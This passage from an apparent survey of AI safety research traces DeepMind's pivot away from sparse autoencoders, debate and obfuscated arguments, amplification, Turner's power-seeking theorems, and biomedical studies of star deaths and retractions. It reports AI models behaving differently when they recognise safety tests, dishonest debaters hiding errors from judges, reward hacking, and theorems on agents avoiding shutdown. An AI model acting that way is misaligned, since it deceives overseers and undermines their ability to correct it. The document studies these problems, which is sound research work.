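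Farrell and colleagues (2024), not Google DeepMind, ran the tests on unlearning that DeepMind's post cites. Unlearning means making a model forget something, and they tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding related features at fixed values. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this was less effective than the rival methods. The DeepMind post also cites negative results by Wu and colleagues on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, and by Apollo Research on detecting deception.

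Smith and colleagues did not consider any one of these failures decisive, but several together are stronger evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that sparse autoencoders are a major advance rather than a minor tool. The reader expects a major advance to lose such a comparison half the time, because the task might not suit it, and a minor tool to lose 90 percent of the time. One loss lowers the reader's estimate from 50 to 36 percent, and four independent losses lower it to about 9 percent. If the four count as only two independent losses because they share authors and models, the estimate falls to about 24 percent.

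A member of the team gave a similar explanation in reply to Marks, attributing the change of view to failures on several tasks, flaws in the features themselves, and how few successes there were outside discovery and rather contrived problems. One such flaw is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. For other flaws, the post cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Apollo Research, MIT and many other places.

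Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some of them supported a broader conclusion. He argued that when a method that involves no interpretation beats a sparse autoencoder, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not only of autoencoders. He counted an ordinary linear probe as such a method because it classifies prompts without explaining anything.

### The December 2025 statement

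On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the wider change. The team no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering, or explaining everything a network computes. Instead, it would work on problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and measure its progress on tasks with clear results. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described the change as one his team had already made.

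The team's reasons were partly technical. Autoencoders still reconstructed activations imperfectly, and larger ones kept finding new concepts that smaller ones had missed. Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables a part, so disabling it doesn't clearly show what it did. Newer models reason at length, use other software and choose their words partly at random, which makes their computations harder to trace.

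The team also criticised how it had worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It thought it would have learnt faster by testing them on tasks instead of trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently stopped misbehaving in safety tests, but it had also become better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The statement acknowledges that the result could be confounded if the direction itself contained something related to misbehaviour, though the team doubted that it did.

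Google DeepMind kept much of its earlier work. The team still considered sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The autoencoders had revealed, for instance, that models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a person or place. The team planned to keep working with activations but to try simpler methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

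The DeepMind team said it could not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would work with more time, and it did not call that work useless or ask others to stop. It wanted reverse-engineering to be "one bet among several", but thought that most additional researchers would do more good with the pragmatic approach. The team responded to the objection that it was just giving up by saying that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on the aim of making AGI go well.

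The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly valued results within two to five. But it thought frequent feedback would speed up research even if AGI was 20 years away, so someone who expected AGI to be far off could still accept most of its argument.

Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by telling listeners that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". This fairly describes Nanda's pessimism about deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, but it leaves out that his team wanted some ambitious work to continue.

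### How much an outsider could check

Outsiders can check much more of Google DeepMind's case than MIRI's, because MIRI kept most of its later research private and never named the result that had disappointed it in agent foundations. Google DeepMind described its data, methods and scores. The model and the original autoencoders are public, and Kantamneni and colleagues released their code. Anyone who thinks the autoencoders were poor can train a better one and repeat the comparison, though the check would be incomplete because part of DeepMind's main test set came from an internal collection of chats.

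The decision to give up complete reverse-engineering is harder to check than the results on sparse autoencoders. Readers can see that today's tools leave errors, but no experiment shows how much better the tools would be after ten more years of work. The team's advice to other researchers also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. The team believed most of the field favoured curiosity-driven science, but admitted it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

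The team's authority is therefore very little reason to accept the claim about probes, and somewhat more reason to follow its advice about what researchers should work on next.

### Replies from other researchers

In a comment on Google DeepMind's statement, Richard Ngo objected to how the company chose research problems. He thought that asking how work will help, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Ngo added that many AI safety researchers no longer tried to solve alignment, although he later said he mainly meant other parts of the field. He considered agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability almost the only areas of AI safety that were robustly good.

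Rohin Shah, who had also co-authored the earlier negative results, replied that most progress comes from small improvements. He thought methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know in advance that they would work. Ngo wanted a kind of science that would provide that knowledge. They disagreed more about whether people can rely on safety measures they don't fully understand than about interpretability.

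The statement's appendix partly agrees with Ngo. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and reports that the team disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team suspected that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It usually limited an exploration to two weeks, at which point researchers were meant to decide consciously whether to continue.

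Two weeks would still have been far too short for much of the science Ngo had in mind. The limit seems sensible for a new researcher testing an idea about an existing model, but much less so for someone looking for a new theory. The team accepted that it was less suitable for some areas, such as designing new network architectures.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the statement at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Bau compared the field to glassmaking in 17th-century Murano, near Venice, which was going through a similar transformation.

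Another critic, Yogesh, argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that testing interpretability against simple methods would select the wrong research. Interpretability takes extra work that those methods avoid, and the projects that survived the comparison would be those that improved a score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. The team had tried to guard against this by allowing tasks that test understanding. In one, some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Whether this is enough depends on which tasks people choose, and they will be tempted to choose those that are easy to score.

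Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for writing the statement, since "most people pivot quietly", but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He blamed interpretability's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers.

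Hendrycks's scepticism carries some weight because the 2021 list put it on record before the results came in. However, he offered no evidence that people had joined the field out of admiration for Olah. If they did, that would resemble an information cascade into the agenda, and Nanda's prominence could start another out of it.

Four months before the December statement, Christopher Potts of Stanford argued against dismissing interpretability research wholesale. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he recalled that neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning had all been unfashionable before they became central to AI. He therefore worried about steering people away from topics that might turn out to matter, and preferred to judge interpretability "claim by claim". His examples are all areas that recovered, so they can't show how often unfashionable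 areas recover.

Potts did not think interpretability had come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without help from interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for when those tests stopped working. Potts's claim-by-claim standard is compatible with most of what Google DeepMind did, since the team rejected particular claims about sparse autoencoders and kept the tool for other uses.

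Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal opinion, made the most direct defence of the old goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) wrote that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability "have been greatly exaggerated". He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. He valued full understanding partly because it makes it much easier to work out what is happening inside a model.

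In the discussion of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reader asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about an AI, it looks unattainable, because the AI has absorbed more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. This objection is fairly strong against explaining a large language model completely, but it doesn't rule out a complete explanation of one circuit.

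*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from later that December, takes a position between Nanda's and Gao's, arguing that each saw something important and missed something else. It credits the pragmatic approach with grounding research in models' actual behaviour.

### Whether others followed

Some researchers left mechanistic interpretability before Google DeepMind's team published its negative results or its change of strategy. One of them, commenting on the December statement, recalled having explained the move almost a year earlier, so neither publication can have caused it. The researcher had struggled at the time to give a concrete argument beyond a general sense that ambitious work "isn't really working out". It is unclear how much the decision rested on the researcher's own experiments.

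Someone who had worked on Google DeepMind's tests gave a clearer reason. In the discussion with Marks, this person said they had become less hopeful about interpretability in general and had done little mechanistic work since the project's first experiments. In this case, the person's own results do seem to have come before the change. Two accounts are too few to show how often people changed course after seeing their own results and how often they copied a well-known team, and those who copied would be less likely to write about it.

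The count of 2025 papers in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that interpretability as a whole did not collapse that year. But the count combines all methods and covers the whole year, so the number of papers on sparse autoencoders could have fallen after the negative results without a noticeable drop in the total. The December statement also came too late to have much effect on the year's papers.

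Anthropic continued with cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, and researchers used them to discover that a model was planning ahead. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts from an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is happening. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but was wary of focusing on them during the research. At OpenAI, Gao and his colleagues were still working on circuits at the end of 2025.

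Google DeepMind did not drop sparse autoencoders completely either. Three weeks after the December statement, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced the successor to its collection of them. This fits the team's position that autoencoders are worth having but should not take up most of the field's effort.

The aims of some research outside Google DeepMind also changed. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, starts from the problem that some of an autoencoder's features don't correspond to concepts that people can understand and use. It suggests either looking for a better way to divide up a network's activity or letting users question and edit models in ordinary language. Other researchers can examine this technical limitation, which would be a reason to change methods even if Google DeepMind had never announced a pivot.

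## Debate, amplification and the power-seeking theorems after their authors moved on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its largest goal without changing employers. Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, has changed employers three times since 2018 and still works on debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. His co-author Paul Christiano left both debate and iterated amplification, a related method he had proposed, to work on other problems. Alexander Turner still thinks his theorems about power-seeking AI are correct but no longer thinks they are very informative about the systems that companies train.

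### How debate is supposed to work

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of, which fails when people can't tell which answers are right. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed a game to help people judge such answers. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

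Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses, so the judge doesn't need to compare every destination.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. They also studied an idealised version in which a fast program replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They proved that, with perfect play, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

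One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After 40 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

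Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only". Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a simple classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six pixels of each image, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### The obstacle that Barnes and Christiano found

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and fixed several problems along the way. For example, dishonest debaters could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, so the new rules let opponents question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate.

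In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and could not fix the problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this example, but they could build more convincing ones for all the physics questions they had been studying.

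The difficulty grows with the length of the argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find it 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, the judge can't distinguish the argument from a sound one whose opponent insists that there must be an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument whose steps humans could understand, even if the whole argument was impossibly long, but they now called this hope "overly optimistic". A judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They began looking instead at ways to trust what a model learns from its training data, a problem they thought was better suited to theory or machine-learning experiments than to human debates.

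This reason for moving on is much more useful than "too slow" because Barnes and Christiano published examples of the problem and a method for making more, so other researchers could test the problem or look for a way around it. Irving and others had already raised a theoretical version, and the experiments showed that people could exploit it in ordinary language.

### New protocols and new employers

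Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. In 2023 he and two Google DeepMind colleagues, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, published a new version of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that an honest debater could win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that used exponentially more.

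The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the length of the human-checkable version grows with the cube of the AI's version, an argument that takes the AI 10,000 steps becomes a trillion steps when written out for people.

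Irving then joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the original idea of examining only part of an argument. Their protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

- Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
- Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, without having to find an error.
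- Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim.

If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob therefore wins, whereas under the old rules he lost. He needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

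An honest Alice can now lose too, because Bob can give low probabilities to true claims. She needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument with 20 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If each step is 99 percent likely, the conclusion is 82 percent likely, but if each is 95 percent likely, the conclusion is only 36 percent likely. If Alice instead has 21 independent pieces of evidence and needs only a majority to hold, her conclusion is almost certain in both cases. The protocol rejects a true claim if its only arguments are unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

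The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. By July 2026, three researchers from outside the original team, at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, had found and fixed the error. They became co-authors.

Barnes was impressed by the work, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and the protocol doesn't appear to solve her original examples. Her objection seems right, because many mathematical proofs have the same fragile structure as the 20-step argument, and a judge who rejected them all would avoid being fooled but would not identify the sound ones.

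### From protocol to safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one in which debate supplies the training signal. It focuses on situations where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, so the system only has to behave well on average. It also acknowledges that debate might not work when debaters have limited computing power, the problem Barnes and Christiano described five years earlier.

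*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole area of research. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers tend to write one after development to justify deploying the system. This criticism is about how people use safety cases, so it would apply even if debate worked perfectly.

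There is now a good deal of experimental work on debate, much of it by other groups. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as his group's main agenda in this area and a "fork" of the 2018 ideas. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker model give more accurate rewards. It cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods across four games. In that comparison, debate did best at a fixed skill gap between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. It trains a strong model using rewards from a weaker one that stays fixed during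 training.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgments across five experiments with 507 participants, but had mixed results in more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent (*p* = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 percent (*p* = 0.068). Neither result is strong evidence on its own. Even if debate had no effect, about two in 40 experiments would produce a *p*-value below 0.05.

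Obfuscated arguments may still be a problem for debate. In 2025, a researcher involved in the institute's debate work said that most experiments since the original had been too weak to detect them.

### What kept debate going

In 2026 Irving left government to found Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from the singular learning theory group Timaeus. Its founders warn that debate is "useless" if honest play is the best strategy in theory but ordinary training never reaches it. Besides debate, they list agent foundations among their interests.

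According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and had nearly 30 staff by August. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the UK institute's Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects. Both sums cover many kinds of alignment research, so we can't tell from them how much money debate receives.

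New employers and new results both helped research on debate continue. The employers came first each time, as Irving was working at Google DeepMind before the 2023 protocol existed and at the institute before the 2025 one. A salary gave him time to keep working on a problem that had no known solution. The results then gave other people something to check, and two more theory papers followed in 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. This order of events doesn't prove that the research would have stopped without Irving. Vojtěch Kovařík had already published an experiment with debate in 2019, and Bowman's group might have continued the work.

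### Amplification and factored cognition

Iterated amplification is meant to build a strong supervisor out of many calls to a weaker one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the replies. Together, the person and the copies can answer harder questions than either could alone. Developers then train the model to give the combined answers directly, and the person uses the improved model to help with even harder questions. If each question splits into three, ten rounds can cover 59,049 small questions, though nobody has to combine more than three answers at once.

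Christiano and colleagues showed that amplification worked on algorithmic tasks, where it is clear how to divide a problem. They left open whether people could divide the messier questions that matter for alignment. The assumption that people can is known as factored cognition, and the nonprofit Ought set out to test it.

Ought first had people divide up tasks, then had them divide up the job of judging an answer. At the time, its chief executive explained that the experiments were small and changed from week to week because their purpose so far was to improve the set-up, not to collect data. They could therefore hardly have refuted factored cognition. Ought ended its experiments on dividing up evaluation at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which was initially a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant.

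A forum user who had seen strong early endorsements of Ought's experiments was confused about what Elicit had to do with alignment. An Ought co-founder replied that Elicit would help show how to train AI on steps that people can understand, which might be safer than training it only on final results. By that account, Ought had revised its agenda and was testing the same idea through a product.

In September 2023 Ought made Elicit a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it (Ought, 2023). Ought said that Elicit could raise more money and grow faster this way, and that the deal made financial sense for Ought, which kept a stake. Christiano was one of the three independent board members who approved the sale. The stated reasons don't bear on whether people can divide hard questions into easy ones, and outsiders can't easily check them because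 they depend on a private valuation.

The case against amplification itself comes from *Debate update*, where Barnes and Christiano wrote that obfuscated arguments might be "an important quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification. Such a limitation restricts how large a problem a method can handle but doesn't refute the method, since small problems may still be worth solving. But the later repairs rely on a second player who disputes the first one's claims, and standard amplification has no such player.

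Amplification has mostly become part of other work. On the interview podcast AXRP in 2021, Barnes described debate as "pretty closely related" to amplification. When asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller named Bowman and Alex Gray of OpenAI as interested, and mentioned machine-learning research that divides reasoning into small steps without calling it factored cognition (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*). Resolution now lists amplification next to debate as one method of supervising strong systems. Its proponents dropped it as a separate programme, and a newcomer would have trouble finding a group that works mainly on it.

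### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and his co-authors posted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* online in 2019 and published it at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2021. They studied optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that collect as much reward as possible.

A small example illustrates the main idea of the power-seeking theorems. An agent can let someone shut it down, or it can stay on and then choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. A reward function gives each of the four possibilities a value. If a reward function gives shutdown the highest value, swapping that value with the one for A, B or C produces three reward functions for which staying on is best. If the four values are random, an optimal agent will therefore stay on with probability 3/4.

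*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a far more general version for environments with symmetries of this kind, including many in which someone can shut down the agent. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which is what "power" means here.

The paper measures power roughly by how much reward an optimal agent could expect from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. It doesn't claim that optimal agents always prefer more power. An appendix gives an example in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be optimal.

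### Why Turner changed his mind

Turner doubts whether the theorems apply to trained AI systems. In an early forum exchange, a critic told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because in anything like the real world an optimal policy would need infinite computation and would be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note saying that the critic had been "very right" and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful.

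Turner's wider views began to change in early 2022. He told Shapira in the interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Quintin Pope, a researcher at his university, had pointed out real confusions in the usual arguments that alignment is hard. Turner and Pope later developed shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values.

Later that year, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* acknowledged that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. It replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices toward different outcomes.

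The four-outcome example shows why this is enough. Suppose the agent considers two of the four outcomes good enough and picks one of them at random, instead of looking for the best one. Shutdown is one of the two in half of all cases, and the agent then picks it half the time. It therefore chooses shutdown with probability 1/4 and stays on with probability 3/4, the same probabilities as for the optimal agent.

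When he announced this result, Turner criticised the 2021 paper for treating reward as the thing a trained system tries to get. In reinforcement learning, reward changes a network after it acts, and can strengthen a habit without making the network want reward. Turner still liked both papers and thought the newer one could apply to realistic agents, but he had been reluctant to publicise it because he feared it would reinforce misleading ideas about AI. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) was more critical, writing that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving the theorems.

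Readers can check Turner's reasons without deferring to him, because the theorems state their assumptions and anyone can ask whether training satisfies them. Neither theorem shows that a trained system will favour staying on, because developers don't choose goals at random. Even if most possible goals favour staying on, training could easily produce one of the exceptions.

The revision doesn't show that trained systems are safe, either. Irving argued in a 2026 interview that gathering resources and preserving options are ordinary parts of good planning, so better planners will tend to do both. His argument doesn't assume that agents are optimal or depend on counting reward functions.

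### Whether the correction reached later readers

Turner added disclaimers to the online version of the 2021 paper, but the abstract on the conference's website has none, so readers who find the paper there may miss the correction.

Later papers handle it unevenly. Turner and Tadepalli mention the problem with optimality in their abstract. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* concludes that such theorems don't support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. It cites both of Turner's papers when it introduces the theorems, but doesn't mention there that Turner had come to doubt how people used the first. The omission does little harm here because Thorstad already rejects the inference, but it would matter more in a paper that cited the 2021 theorem as evidence about real systems.

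Other people worked on the subject both before and after Turner changed his mind. Thorstad also cites a 2015 result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. Turner moved to other research and joined Google DeepMind. His resignation in 2026, over the company's contract with the Pentagon, was unrelated to the theorems.

| | Debate | Amplification | Power-seeking theorems |
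|---|---|---|---|
| What the proponents did | Irving continued elsewhere; Barnes and Christiano turned to other methods | Christiano moved on; Ought built a product, then sold it | Turner kept the theorems but rejected a common use of them |
| Published reason | Obfuscated arguments | Obfuscated arguments; for Ought's sale, money and growth | Trained systems are not optimal and need not pursue reward |
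| Could others check it? | Yes, with published examples | The technical reason, yes; the business reason, mostly not | Yes, from the theorems' assumptions |
| Was a second group at work? | Yes, on a small scale by 2019 | Ought until 2019; later, interested individuals | Yes, from 2015 |
| Later output | New protocols in 2023 and 2025; more theory and experiments in 2026 | Little under its own name | A broader theorem in 2022, another group's in 2023, and outside criticism |

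## What other fields show about ideas whose champions leave or recant

Alignment research is too young and too small to show what usually happens to an idea after its main proponent leaves. Debate, amplification and the power-seeking theorems are only three cases, each with its own complications. Biomedicine has thousands of narrow research areas and detailed publication records, which economists have used to measure what follows when a leading scientist dies or a journal retracts a paper. Psychology and philosophy also have well-known authors who publicly rejected their own ideas.

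### When a leading scientist dies

When MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations, the agenda lost its backers, and outsiders learnt that well-informed people had lost hope in it. Either could have led other people to work on it less. Cases in which an idea's champion died help separate the two effects, because the death is unrelated to the idea's merit.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. They took the papers that each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used PubMed, the US database of biomedical research, to find other papers on the same topic. They counted each original paper and its related papers as one subfield, for a total of 3,076. PubMed's algorithm compares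 papers' keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use their authors or references.

They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper on yeast in *Science* in 1998. To match it, the researchers looked for other papers in *Science* that year with a similar number of authors and citations, from the laboratory of a living eminent scientist within five years of Herskowitz's age. Ten papers qualified, including one on hepatitis C. The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths, so the deaths are a plausible cause of the differences that appeared afterwards.

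The dead scientist's coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the gain from non-coauthors offset the loss from coauthors. Overall output rose by about 5 percent, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, followed the same pattern.

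Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but brought ideas from elsewhere, and most of the growth was in papers that did not cite the dead scientist. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

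The stars probably did not keep these people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH panel that judges grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist. In line with this, output by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the death of a highly cited star and about 4 percent after that of a less cited one. The rise also tended to be smaller in close-knit subfields, though that evidence is weaker.

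These results suggest that losing a leader does not by itself drive other people away. If outsiders do less work on an idea for years after its champion leaves, something else is probably responsible, such as the champion's loss of hope. Suppose outsiders publish 10 percent less after the champion leaves, but would have published 8.6 percent more if the champion had died. Their output is then 0.90/1.086, or about 83 percent, of what it would have been after a death. The champion's loss of hope, together with any other differences between an exit and a death, would account for the reduction of about 17 percent.

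That calculation assumes a small field would react to a death as biomedicine does, which is doubtful. Collaborators wrote only about 11 percent of the papers in the average subfield, so a small percentage gain among everyone else could make up for their losses. If collaborators had written 60 percent of the papers, the same two percentage changes would have reduced total output by about 9 percent. The gains and losses balance when collaborators write about 29 percent. Nobody has measured MIRI's share of agent foundations work, but it was surely well above 29 percent in the years when MIRI employed most of the people on the original problem list.

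The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they must have moved some of their effort from other subjects. US medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, most of whom had salaries and could apply to a large public agency for funding. Agent foundations, by contrast, has few neighbouring fields with researchers to spare, and a newcomer without a university post would have to persuade one of a handful of donors to fund them.

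Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are much smaller. They suggest that leadership might change more easily where people mostly work alone, which would help agent foundations. But MIRI's leaders are alive and still publicly pessimistic, so newcomers may feel obliged to answer them before starting work. The researchers who lost their institutional home at MIRI also had to find new salaries, which a dead scientist's collaborators mostly did not have to do.

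### When a journal retracts a paper

A retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, is the closest thing to a proponent's exit for which anyone has measured the effect on related work. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) found in *Retractions* that citations to papers on similar topics fell by 5 to 10 percent after a retraction and did not recover.

These neighbouring papers all appeared before the retraction and shared no authors with the retracted paper. The retraction did not alter their contents, so any drop in citations had to come from a change in how other scientists regarded them or in how many people still worked on the topic. The comparison group consisted of papers immediately before or after the neighbouring papers in the same journal issue.

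In a manuscript of the study, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) report that the retracted papers lost about 69 percent of their yearly citations and their neighbours 5.7 percent. The average retracted paper with clearly unusable results had about 60 neighbours, so these small losses added up. The effect on neighbours depended on why the journal had withdrawn the paper:

| Reason for the retraction | Retracted papers | Change in citations to neighbouring papers |
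|---|---|---|
| Results still usable, as with most plagiarism and duplicate publication | 202 | No clear change |
| Results in doubt, for example because nobody could repeat them | 289 | −8.7% |
| Results unusable | 589 | −6.2% |
| Unusable because of an honest mistake | About 180 | No fall on average |
| Unusable because of deliberate deception | About 360 | −7.8% |

*The last two rows are subsets of the 589. For 24 other retractions, the researchers could not find a reason.*

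Vague doubt about a result did at least as much damage to neighbouring papers as clear proof that it was worthless (−8.7 versus −6.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error). An honest mistake seems to have done no harm to neighbouring papers, even though it left the paper that contained it unusable. One explanation is that a contaminated sample or a coding error is specific to one laboratory, so other scientists had no reason to suspect the rest of the field.

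Scientists may have avoided these fields because they had learnt that the research was unpromising, or because they feared for their own reputations. To separate the two explanations, Azoulay and colleagues compared citations from companies with citations from universities and other research institutes, assuming that company scientists care less about their standing among academics. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by about 73 percent. Academics also cut their citations to the neighbouring papers by about 5 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for companies. This suggests that part of the academic reaction was stigma, though the researchers do not claim to have ruled out other explanations. For instance, fraud in one paper could make people reasonably suspect undiscovered fraud in related papers.

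The case of Woo-Suk Hwang shows the harm an overreaction can do. In a 2005 paper, he claimed to have isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Within a year, the journal retracted the paper because of evidence of fraud. The South Korean government cut back stem cell research for five years, and some researchers elsewhere stopped working on the subject. In late 2007, a Harvard group showed that some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells.

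Retractions of papers with unusable results also reduced new work in the surrounding fields, where the number of new papers fell by about 27 percent relative to similar fields. The number of NIH grants fell by about 68 percent, but this figure probably exaggerates the response of funders. It includes only grants that later led to a paper in the field, so it falls automatically when fewer people publish there.

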